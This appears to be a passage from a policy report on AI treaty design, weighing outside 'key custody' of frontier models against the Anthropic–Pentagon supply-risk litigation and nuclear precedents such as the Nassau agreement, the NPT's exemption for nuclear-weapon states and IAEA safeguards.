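Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August 2026. The law in that case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition. She noted that the government had backed away from its claim about secret access and now relied mainly on a lack of trust.

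Lin concluded that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them and had denied it a fair chance to respond first. The evidence included an email of 4 March, the day after the designation, in which Michael told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The government was also still discussing how to use Mythos. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

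The other law, passed in 2018, is broader, and only the federal appeals court in Washington could review the designation made under it. In April the court refused to suspend the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed one company's financial losses against the danger of managing the military's AI supply during a war.

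In the final ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, No. 26-1049, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, read the 2018 law as covering any person who might manipulate a product to deny its function, even with good motives. As Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion, the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

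Anthropic's lack of a kill switch did not change the result. Katsas reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* reports that he made the same point at a hearing in May, saying that AI would be totally different in three months. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at that hearing. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the opinion also took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail.

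Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", so Henderson took the word to mean deliberate, deceptive subversion, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept whatever the secretary demanded or risk the same label.

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so both rulings can stand. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic complained that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse wrote that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

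### What the dispute implies for a foreign key

Anthropic, an American company, had no technical control over the model it had delivered, and it prohibited two uses that the Pentagon said it did not want. American leaders still called these restrictions a veto and treated them as intolerable. A foreign key holder could actually block any use of the model, so the same officials would almost certainly object more strongly.

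The Pentagon could cite the majority's reading of the 2018 law to exclude a model if a foreign ministry could withhold one of its keys. The ministry would clearly be a person who might deny a product's function, since the agreement gives it that job. The law permits this exclusion but does not require it, and Congress could make an exception for a treaty. The ruling therefore does not legally bar key custody, but it suggests that judges would defer to a secretary who objected.

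Katsas's argument about new versions also makes a start-up key less reassuring to a defence ministry. If the armed forces want a better model every few months, they will need the outsiders' consent each time. The outsiders could refuse, leaving them with an ageing model while the rival's forces adopted newer ones.

The Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's terms is only a limited guide to how it would respond to a treaty, because governments often consider limits in a negotiation that they would reject from a supplier. Anthropic's terms placed no limit on China, so the Pentagon had nothing to gain by accepting them. Under a treaty, it would give up some freedom of action in exchange for restraint by its main rival.

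Lin's findings also raise the possibility that the fear of sabotage was partly a pretext. If so, the dispute is better evidence that this administration dislikes conditions than that military planners fear a shut-off. Either attitude would lead it to refuse a key, but a later administration might not share the dislike of conditions. The dispute also isn't evidence about Beijing, and no comparable dispute between the Chinese armed forces and an AI supplier appears to have become public.

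The Pentagon's move away from Anthropic suggests that armed forces can survive the loss of one model. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from the company by early September 2026. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon expected to move the rest by October. But the move took half a year, and rival companies had models of similar quality to sell. A treaty that locked every frontier model would leave no substitute of that quality, and a war might be over in less than half a year.

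### Britain's exception for supreme national interests

A government worried about its military options could ask for an escape clause, as Britain did in December 1962. The United States had just cancelled Skybolt, an air-launched missile that Britain was relying on to keep its nuclear bombers useful. At Nassau, President John Kennedy agreed with Prime Minister Harold Macmillan to sell Britain submarine-launched Polaris missiles. Britain would build the submarines and warheads itself.

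In return, Britain assigned the force to NATO and promised to use it for the alliance's defence, except when the British government decided that "supreme national interests" were at stake. The agreement did not define these interests, and nobody could overrule the government's judgement of them. British crews controlled the submarines, and Polaris, unlike the Thor missiles, had no second key in American hands, so Britain could have broken its promise at any time even without the exception.

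Kennedy offered France similar terms, but President Charles de Gaulle turned them down within a month because he preferred a force under French control alone.

An AI agreement based on the Nassau agreement would supplement the sealed vault with a legal rule for when the owner may open it. The owner would promise to run its treaty-limited models only with the outsiders' consent, unless it judged that supreme national interests were at stake.

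The promise was useful at Nassau because the two governments were allies. The United States wanted to influence Britain's plans and did not need to restrain an enemy. Between Washington and Beijing, any crisis serious enough for the outsiders to refuse would probably also be serious enough for the owner to claim the exception.

Britain never had to invoke its exception, since it never fired a Polaris missile in war. The armed forces might want to invoke an exception for an AI model every week. The parties could limit the clause to, say, an armed attack on the owner's territory, and require a public announcement each time it is used. That would make abusing the clause politically riskier, but the owner would still decide when it applied.

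### Leaving out military models

The simplest way to protect military options is to exempt military models from key custody. The European Union's AI Act has a similar exemption, which Constantin notes leaves out defence entirely. For key custody, the difficulty is deciding which models are military.

The same model can serve very different agencies. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that in April 2026 both NASA and the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, were deploying Mythos. Defence contractors had also built Claude into their own products. If one military customer were enough for an exemption, almost every frontier model would qualify. If the exemption covered only models used exclusively by the armed forces, a government could train a separate military version of its best model and keep it outside the agreement.

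Weights are also harder to exempt than nuclear material. The standard IAEA inspection agreement allows a country without nuclear weapons to withdraw uranium from inspection to fuel a submarine. The submarine holds a fixed amount, and uranium in its reactor cannot be used elsewhere at the same time. Weights can be copied, so a single exempt copy of a model would make the lock on all the others pointless, unless the military version were a truly separate model.

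A narrower exemption might cover only particular machines. The owner could use the method that Scher and Thiergart describe to encrypt some copies so that they ran only on, say, 5,000 declared military chips and needed no outside key. Every other copy would need the outsiders' consent to run. The armed forces would then have a model that no foreigner could switch off, and the rival would know roughly how much the armed forces could do with it.

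This is probably the best of the military exemptions, but it has two serious problems. The army would guard the chips that are meant to keep the weights from leaking. The exemption would also cover the uses that a rival most wants to restrain. A Chinese general might care little whether an American bank needed a foreign key if American cyber forces did not.

### Binding both rivals

Another reply is that a military loss matters less if the rival suffers it too. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, with each side's inspectors watching the other's work. So leading military powers can give up valuable weapons, even in unequal numbers, if their rivals do too.

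The end of that treaty illustrates the fear of evasion. The United States accused Russia of developing and deploying a banned missile, Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew in 2019. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles. An AI agreement between the United States and China would raise the same worry about any third country that was catching up.

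Destroying missiles also left both sides in sole command of their remaining weapons. Under key custody, each country would keep its model but need someone else's consent to use it. For a military planner, this may be worse than having no model, because a force without one at least plans to operate without it.

Talks between the two governments have so far produced much weaker commitments. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that China's account repeated Xi's usual call for human control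 of AI without singling out military decisions, and that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

When President Joe Biden met Xi in Lima in November 2024, both governments' published accounts said that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would be much broader, covering every military decision involving AI. It may be missing from the written statements because the two sides disagreed, or only because they had not yet settled the wording.

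Even a written version would not bring the two countries close to key custody, because each country's own officers would be the humans in control and neither side would gain any power over the other's models. The American position on outside enforcement is consistent. The Pentagon said it did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, but it would not let Anthropic hold it to that. Bessent's agreement likewise gave nobody outside the government a way to enforce it.

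### Locking only the most capable models

An agreement could also exempt today's military models and lock only models above an agreed level of capability. The armed forces would then give up only capabilities they had never had, which governments find easier to accept than losing existing ones. Treaties of 1967 and 1971 banned nuclear weapons from orbit and from the seabed, where no country had placed any. But neither superpower expected to gain much from putting weapons there, whereas both leading AI states expect to gain a great deal from better models.

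The limit would also restrict armed forces more over time. Suppose the parties set it two generations above the models their forces now use, and a new generation arrives every six months. After a year, the limit would start to block the models the forces wanted next. If the parties raised it with each generation, it would never restrain anyone. If they left it in place, cheating would become more rewarding with each generation, because a secret model could be further ahead of the permitted ones.

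A more selective limit would lock only models with a particular dangerous ability, such as designing biological weapons. Both countries have renounced these weapons by treaty, so their armed forces should have no declared use for that ability. But a general model with that ability would probably also be very good at the intelligence and cyber work that both armed forces want.

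## How the Non-Proliferation Treaty came to exempt the nuclear-weapon states

A leading AI state that found outside keys too burdensome could ask for an exemption, like the one five states have from nuclear inspection under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1946, the United States had proposed a more equal arrangement, in which an international body would have run the most dangerous nuclear plants everywhere, including in America.

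### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. On 14 June its delegate to a new UN commission on atomic energy, the financier Bernard Baruch, offered to give them up. Under his plan, an international authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest.

The American officials and scientists who devised the scheme doubted that inspectors could catch a government cheating in its own plants. They therefore proposed that only the authority could run enrichment plants, which concentrate the kind of uranium that bombs need. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation, and nobody would have to prove what its owner intended.

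Baruch added that violators should be punished and that no permanent member of the UN Security Council should be able to veto the punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months, and work out the controls afterwards.

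The Soviet Union had several reasons to refuse Baruch's version. The United States could usually count on a majority at the UN, so without the veto Moscow would have had no protection against a hostile vote. Foreign managers would have run plants on Soviet territory and learned a good deal about the country's secretive economy. If the plan had collapsed halfway, the Soviet Union would already have opened itself up while the Americans still had their bombs. In August 1945 Stalin had also ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb, which the plan would have ended.

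Ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the plan in December 1946. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the talks petered out. Historians still dispute whether Baruch's position on the veto doomed the plan or whether Stalin would have refused any version. The leading country made the offer and the country behind turned it down, whereas with AI keys one would expect the leader to refuse. But the offer required little of the United States at first, since it would have given up its bombs last.

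### What the treaty requires of each side

The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. By then Washington and Moscow shared an interest in keeping more countries from getting the bomb. They jointly chaired the disarmament talks in Geneva that produced the NPT, which the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency considered the Johnson administration's main achievement in arms control.

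The treaty gives its two classes of member different duties:

| Article | Nuclear-weapon states | All other members |
|---|---|---|
| I | Must not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, or help other states to acquire them | No duty |
| II | No duty | Must not make, receive or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons |
| III | Must export nuclear material and key equipment to other states only under safeguards | Same export rule, and must accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities |
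| VI | Must negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament | Same |

Article I bars the nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", which would include an international agency. The five states that the treaty exempts from inspection therefore can't hand their weapons to an outside custodian, though the treaty doesn't forbid them to give an outsider a veto. American officials took "control" to mean the ability to fire a weapon without a nuclear-weapon state's agreement, which left room for two-key arrangements like the earlier one for the Thor missiles.

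Article VI has no deadline and specifies no number of weapons to destroy.

Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968, so no country could qualify by rushing to test. China had first tested little more than two years before the cutoff. China and France did not join until 1992, but the definition allowed them to join as nuclear-weapon states. India, which first tested in 1974, could join only by giving up its weapons.

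The treaty's line between nuclear-weapon states and other countries recorded who had tested a bomb, so nobody had to agree that these five countries deserved one. But it left a large exemption, because Article III doesn't require inspections in nuclear-weapon states, even of civil power stations. *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (Hibbs, 2013) quotes a history by David Fischer, according to which nobody seriously proposed safeguards in these states for many years after the IAEA was founded in 1957. They already had nuclear arms, and the aim was to keep other countries from getting them.

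### Johnson's offer

A state that is allowed to have nuclear weapons can reasonably keep inspectors out of its bomb factories, but that doesn't justify exempting its civil reactors and fuel plants. American allies resented the civil exemption because inspections would expose their own nuclear companies to a risk of industrial espionage and to expenses that competitors in the nuclear-weapon states didn't have.

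An official history that the U.S. Department of State declassified in 2018 records how the allies argued about safeguards in September 1967. On September 1, the Soviet delegate in Geneva, Alexei Roshchin, had offered a compromise text that would require every state without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material, under agreements that would take effect within about two years.

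When NATO's council discussed the text on 13 September, West Germany's ambassador called it discriminatory. He disliked it more than the American draft, which an Anglo-American offer to accept inspections too had made less unfair. Italy's ambassador also objected to the discrimination, and wanted five years instead of two. Because the Soviet Union would plainly never accept inspection, Canada was willing to drop its objection, but only if the United States and Britain publicly promised to accept safeguards on their peaceful activities.

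The exemption embarrassed the Americans too. Roshchin's text applied safeguards to a state's nuclear activities "anywhere", which raised the question of whether they would cover a plant in France controlled by a country without nuclear weapons. The American delegation in Geneva advised against asking for a sentence saying that the treaty's safeguards stopped at the borders of nuclear-weapon states, because it would raise "awkward questions about unsafeguarded activities in nuclear-weapon countries". The delegation suggested less explicit wording instead.

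President Lyndon Johnson publicly promised on 2 December 1967, the 25th anniversary of the first sustained nuclear chain reaction, that the United States would accept safeguards too. As von Baeckmann recounts, Johnson said the country was "not asking any country to accept safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves". He offered to let the IAEA apply safeguards to all American nuclear activities except those with "direct national security significance", once safeguards applied under the treaty. Britain made a similar offer two days later.

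The Senate Foreign Relations Committee called the offer "critical" in winning over countries such as Germany and Japan (*The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency Regarding Safeguards in the United States*, 2004), but it was writing decades later, in support of another American concession of the same kind. Canada's condition is better evidence, since its ambassador stated it privately during the bargaining. Despite the offer, Euratom's members still held out for a larger role for their own inspectors.

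Johnson's promise also left the exemption in the treaty, and the United States would decide for itself which activities had direct national security significance.

### The five voluntary offer agreements

All five nuclear-weapon states eventually signed voluntary offer agreements, under which the IAEA may inspect facilities that the state itself has put forward. The agreements differ a good deal in scope:

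| State | First in force | What the state offers |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1978 | All nuclear material and facilities, except for national security reasons |
| United States | 1980 | All nuclear material and facilities, except those of direct national security significance |
| France | 1981 | Nuclear material that France designates |
| Soviet Union (now Russia) | 1985 | Some peaceful facilities on a list that it supplies |
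| China | 1989 | Some peaceful facilities on a list that it supplies |

The United States took 13 years to put Johnson's promise into effect. Like Britain, it had waited for several major countries without nuclear weapons to conclude their own inspection agreements.

Under these agreements, the state gives the IAEA a list of eligible facilities, the IAEA selects some of them, and inspectors check the nuclear material there. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation explains in its *Voluntary Offer Agreement* that it sends the IAEA accounting reports and basic design information for every facility on the list. The IAEA therefore has some information about British plants that it never visits.

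The text mostly follows the standard agreement for countries without nuclear weapons, under which inspectors check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. In a nuclear-weapon state, they instead check that nobody has withdrawn material from civil use except as the agreement allows. According to von Baeckmann, the state can withdraw material at any time if it gives notice first. Britain can also take whole facilities off the list for national security reasons, although it said in 1998 that it would withdraw only small amounts of material unsuitable for explosives.

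The five nuclear-weapon states' right to withdraw material from safeguards weakens what the IAEA can conclude. The *Hiroshima Report 2026* (Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace, 2026) quotes the agency's finding for 2024 that safeguarded material in these states had "remained in peaceful activities or had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for". That finding would still have been true if one of their governments had given notice and sent a tonne of plutonium to its weapons programme.

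Some of this inspection is not entirely voluntary, because countries that sell nuclear material often insist on safeguards. The first four agreements suspend those older arrangements only while the state keeps at least an equivalent amount of material under the new one. According to Hibbs, the IAEA inspects an enrichment plant in China because Russia, which supplied it, required this in the contract. Similar clauses put some plutonium in France and Britain under inspection.

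### The American national security exclusion

After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly next to sites that IAEA inspectors were visiting. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the model Additional Protocol, which requires governments to provide more information and lets inspectors visit undeclared sites. During the negotiations, many countries without nuclear weapons urged the United States to accept the new measures too, and it signed its own version in June 1998.

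The American protocol repeats the full text of the IAEA's Model Additional Protocol and adds two provisions. The first is the national security exclusion, which lets the United States deny the IAEA access to activities of direct national security significance, and to any places or information connected with them. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Passes Additional Protocol* reports that Washington has "sole discretion" over when to use the exclusion. So the IAEA has nobody to appeal to if it thinks an excluded site has little to do with security.

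The second addition concerns managed access, which means inspection with measures to protect secrets, such as covering equipment or escorting the inspectors. Every country with a protocol can manage access to protect commercial secrets, safety or information that would help someone build a bomb. The United States can also do so to protect national security. It told the IAEA that it intended to make "full and repeated use" of both additions.

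Mark Esper, then a deputy assistant secretary of defense, assured senators in January 2004 that the exclusion let the government deny inspectors access "anytime, anyplace", according to Arms Control Association's *Lugar Says Some Administration Officials Undermining Bush's Efforts on Additional Protocol*. If inspectors could go only where Washington allowed, senators might reasonably have asked why the country should accept inspection at all. Officials and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee gave several reasons:

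- The inspections had what Susan Burk, an assistant secretary of state, called a "political purpose", which was to show American support for the system.
- American participation would encourage other countries to accept the protocol.
- It would show foreign companies that inspection did not put them at a commercial disadvantage.

The reasons did not include the risk that inspectors might catch the United States doing something wrong. The committee pointed out that the country had a right to nuclear weapons and that there was "little, therefore, for the IAEA to discover here".

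The committee also believed that the American signature had significantly influenced many countries' early decisions to accept the protocol. By March 2004, 81 states had signed a protocol and 39 had brought theirs into force, while the United States had not yet ratified its own. These figures don't show whether the signature was enough to persuade them or whether they cared less about the American example than the committee thought.

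Even this limited commitment met resistance in Washington. Concerns at the Defense Department held up the legislation needed to carry out the protocol, and the committee's chairman, Richard Lugar, complained that some officials were still trying to stall ratification. The Senate approved the protocol unanimously on 31 March 2004. It took effect in January 2009, more than ten years after the United States signed it.

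The other four nuclear-weapon states accepted less inspection than the United States. According to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace, the French and British protocols give inspectors limited access to places beyond the usual ones, while the Russian and Chinese protocols give no such access.

### How few plants the inspectors visit

In 2024, only ten facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states were under IAEA safeguards or held material subject to them:

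| State | Facilities under safeguards in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Britain | 1 enrichment plant, 2 stores |
| France | 1 enrichment plant, 1 fuel factory, 1 reprocessing plant |
| China | 1 enrichment plant, 1 power reactor |
| Russia | 1 store |
| United States | 1 store |

(A reprocessing plant extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel.)

The IAEA doesn't publish how many inspections it makes in these states, but two of the governments do. France had 17 facilities open to regular IAEA inspection in 2024. The agency selected three and made ten visits, totalling 61 person-days. Britain's regulator counted 37 IAEA inspections in its 2024 report.

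India has never joined the NPT, yet the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace lists 16 safeguarded facilities there, more than in all five nuclear-weapon states combined. India put its civil plants under inspection as part of a deal that let it buy nuclear fuel and equipment from abroad.

The number of facilities inspected in the nuclear-weapon states has hardly changed in four decades. In 1986, before China had an agreement, IAEA inspectors worked at nine facilities in the other four. Von Baeckmann estimates that this took about 900 person-days, against 7,400 in countries without nuclear weapons, so the nuclear-weapon states received about 11% of the total inspection effort. Early planners had suggested that the IAEA spend between a fifth and a third of the effort needed to inspect all civil plants in these states, but it never reached that level.

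According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the IAEA carried out inspections in the United States between 1993 and 2004 only at the US government's request, to check material no longer needed for defence. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes a continuing project of this kind. In 2021 the United States asked the agency to consider safeguarding plutonium bound for permanent burial, and technicians have since installed and tested more cameras and measuring equipment at the site that will ship it.

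### Why inspection stayed thin

Secrecy explains some of this, particularly in Russia and China, which offer only the facilities they choose. It can't explain the American and British figures, because both countries offer nearly everything outside their military programmes and the IAEA still selected only one facility in the United States and three in Britain.

Hibbs thinks the main reason is that inspections cost money and would usually achieve little or nothing in a nuclear-weapon state. In 1996 Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, estimated that it would take 35,000 person-days of inspection a year to safeguard all the nuclear material at about 875 locations in the five states and in India, Pakistan and Israel. That was more than four times the 8,200 person-days the IAEA was then using for all its existing inspections. A few years earlier, the IAEA had calculated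 internally that covering just the five states' civil activities would cost over twice its annual safeguards budget.

Inspecting civil plants in nuclear-weapon states has little benefit. A kilogram of plutonium missing in Japan might be the first sign of an illegal bomb, but the same loss from a civil plant in Russia would reveal less, because the government already has thousands of warheads and may lawfully make more.

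Extending inspections to a few civil plants hardly helps. If inspectors cover 19 of a nuclear-weapon state's 20 civil plants, the state can still supply its weapons programme from the last one, or from military plants that nobody inspects. Covering all 20 would at least show that civil material stayed in civil use. It would be far more useful if the state had also agreed to stop producing material for weapons, because inspectors could then check whether it kept that promise. Inspections are therefore a burden from the first plant, but most of their benefit comes only once every plant is covered.

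A treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons would change this calculation, but governments have discussed one since 1993 without concluding it. The IAEA's policy under Mohamed ElBaradei, who led it until 2009, was to add inspections in nuclear-weapon states only if they brought a specific benefit or a member state paid for them. The United States, for example, paid for inspectors to watch it dilute highly enriched uranium into reactor fuel.

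The IAEA's newer planning methods also suit countries without nuclear weapons. Analysts work out how a state might acquire material for a weapon and how long each route would take, then concentrate inspections on the quickest routes. By mid-2025 the IAEA had used the latest version of this method for 45 countries. It has put off deciding how to apply the method to nuclear-weapon states, which already have weapons, so asking how they might acquire the material makes little sense.

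Von Baeckmann argues that even limited inspection helped persuade other countries to accept safeguards, gave inspectors training, and let the IAEA test new techniques at advanced plants. But he concedes that it does not directly help stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

### The IAEA's unused power to hold surplus material

IAEA safeguards leave nuclear material with its owner. The agency's founders also gave it the power to hold the material itself, which would have been much closer to key custody.

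The idea goes back to December 1953, when President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international agency that would collect uranium and other fissile material, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, from countries that had it. The agency would guard the material and supply it for peaceful uses. The IAEA, which opened in 1957, became mainly an inspector and adviser, but its Statute kept part of the plan.

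Article XII.A.5 of the Statute deals with the plutonium and other fissile material that reactors produce as a by-product. Where the IAEA applies safeguards under this article, it may:

1. require the owner to use the material only for peaceful purposes, in research or in reactors that the owner has specified;
2. require the owner to deposit any surplus with the agency, to prevent stockpiling;
3. hold the surplus until the owner asks for it back for a permitted use, and then return it "promptly".

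An owner would keep its title to the plutonium but could no longer use it on a day's notice. The agency would have to return the material for any use that met the rules. Much depends on how soon "promptly" requires the agency to return it, and on who decides whether a proposed use is genuine. An owner of AI models would have the same two worries about an outside key.

The IAEA has never used its power to require a deposit, though governments considered using it in the late 1970s, when several countries planned to extract large amounts of plutonium from used fuel. India had tested a bomb in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, so stocks of civil plutonium looked dangerous. In December 1978 the IAEA convened an expert group to design a system of international plutonium storage.

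The experts agreed on much of the outline. The stores could be next to existing reprocessing plants, so that plutonium would not have to travel far, and the IAEA would control what went in and came out. But the experts could not agree on how much plutonium counted as surplus. A country with a long-term plan to build plutonium-fuelled reactors could argue that none of its plutonium was surplus.

Governments also disagreed about the conditions for releasing plutonium to its owners. Some wanted to require little more than a declaration of how the owner would use it. Others wanted the agency to examine the planned use first and check it afterwards. Stricter conditions would have added more to ordinary safeguards, but countries would have had to trust the agency more with their fuel supply. In 1982 the group reported several alternatives instead of a single plan, and governments dropped the matter.

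This failure is awkward for supporters of custody because the talks covered only civil material, which mostly belonged to countries that already accepted inspection. But storage also became less urgent as many countries postponed or cancelled their plutonium reactors, so the failure doesn't prove that a better design would have failed too.

The IAEA now owns some nuclear fuel. Since 2019 it has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium, which cannot be used directly in a bomb, at a plant in Kazakhstan. A country can apply to buy from the reserve if its normal supply is cut off for political reasons. But the agency bought this uranium, and no government had to surrender anything.

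### How the excluded states have judged the bargain

Almost every country has accepted the treaty's two classes. The treaty has 191 members by the UN's count, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Members may stay even if they think the bargain is unfair, because leaving would alarm their neighbours and might cut off their access to nuclear fuel and technology.

The states without nuclear weapons lost leverage in 1995. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, and that year its members had to decide whether to renew it. They extended it indefinitely in return for further promises on disarmament and regular reviews, so the states without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let it lapse.

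States without nuclear weapons have continued to complain about unequal inspection, with modest results. In 2010 a review conference called for wider safeguards at peaceful facilities in the nuclear-weapon states. Hibbs points out that the agreed text weakened this call by referring to the voluntary agreements and to the IAEA's limited resources. It also put off fully equal inspection until "the complete elimination of nuclear weapons". At a preparatory meeting in 2025, the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, called on the five nuclear-weapon states to accept full safeguards.

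The exemption also gives other countries an argument against accepting more inspection. Brazil told the 2025 meeting that the Additional Protocol was voluntary and that, under the 2010 text, it would become universal only after disarmament. Indonesia has accepted the protocol but objected to any exemption of material or facilities under it. Still, most countries have joined, and 144 had protocols in force by June 2025.

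Hibbs judges that most states without nuclear weapons care far more about disarmament than about equal inspection. The five nuclear-weapon states can point to real progress on disarmament, since the number of nuclear warheads in the world has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000 now. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, made most of the cuts. But New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. All five states are modernising their arsenals, and China is rapidly expanding its own.

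Some states without nuclear weapons have lost patience with the slow pace of disarmament under Article VI. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for all its members. It took effect in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

The latest NPT review conference, held over four weeks in New York, ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document. It was the third in a row to fail, after those of 2015 and 2022. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the latest failure to both the war in Iran and the five nuclear-weapon states' resistance to serious talks about disarmament.

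The immediate dispute was between the United States and Iran. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports, based on interviews with diplomats, that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities had been removed. Those facilities were under IAEA safeguards, so Iran was complaining that a state exempt from full inspection and another nuclear-armed state had bombed sites that inspectors were monitoring. The United States replied that Iran had broken its inspection obligations and had enriched uranium to levels with no civilian purpose.

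The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the final draft to the members, because he could see that they would not agree. A quarrel over one country is weak evidence of what the rest think of the treaty. The changes to the draft are more informative. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states, for all their disagreements, worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament. United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists passages that negotiators weakened or cut, including:

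- criticism of states that were modernising or expanding their arsenals;
- a call for a successor to New START;
- language on promising not to use nuclear weapons first;
- the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely.

The five nuclear-weapon states did not get everything they wanted. The United States tried to remove language supporting the treaty banning nuclear tests, but most other countries kept it in. Still, six countries that press for disarmament, including Brazil, Ireland and South Africa, said afterwards they had expected more flexibility from the nuclear-weapon states. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, warned the five not to assume that other countries would keep their promises not to acquire the bomb if the five ignored their own promise to disarm.

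Under the draft, the next conference, in 2031, would also have held a structured discussion of the nuclear-weapon states' reports on what they had done. On the last day, the United States proposed saving the section on improving reviews by adopting it separately. Japan supported this, but Russia and China objected, and the conference adopted neither that section nor the rest of the draft.

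## Does the nuclear exemption carry over to AI?

Nobody can force the United States or China to hand over keys. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that even the IAEA cannot punish a country that breaks its rules. It reports the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force, but the United States and China can each veto those measures. A treaty that demanded outside keys would bind them only if they agreed to it. Without them, it would cover about a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity, based on the Paris Peace Forum's figures.

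An exemption might persuade the leading AI states to join a treaty, and controls on everyone else could still do a lot of good. Every extra government or company with a dangerous model might misuse it or have it stolen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each holder independently has a 2% chance of causing a disaster in any year. With ten holders, the chance of at least one disaster that year is about 18%. A treaty that exempted two of them and kept the other eight from having such models would cut it to about 4%.

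History offers some support for carrying the exemption over to AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes no exemption in its draft, but it accepts that the NPT generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear states, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built bombs. Strong countries also often get a privileged place in international bodies. Wasil and colleagues note that 13 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology.

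The starting figure of 18% assumes that all ten holders are equally dangerous. If the eight followers have weaker models, and each has only a 0.2% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is 5.5%. The same treaty still lowers it to 4%, but most of the risk before the treaty already came from the two exempt countries.

### Stopping spread or stopping building

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention the strongest precedents for binding rules on AI. But the NPT let five states keep their nuclear weapons, while the Chemical Weapons Convention required every member to destroy its chemical weapons. Which treaty to copy depends on the purpose of the AI agreement.

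The NPT's main purpose was to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Inspectors had little to discover in countries that already had it lawfully, so exempting those countries did little to weaken the treaty. Under an agreement to limit the most capable AI models, however, a forbidden training run would be most likely in the United States or China, so their data centres would be the most useful places to inspect. Exempting them would leave inspectors checking the countries least able to break the limit.

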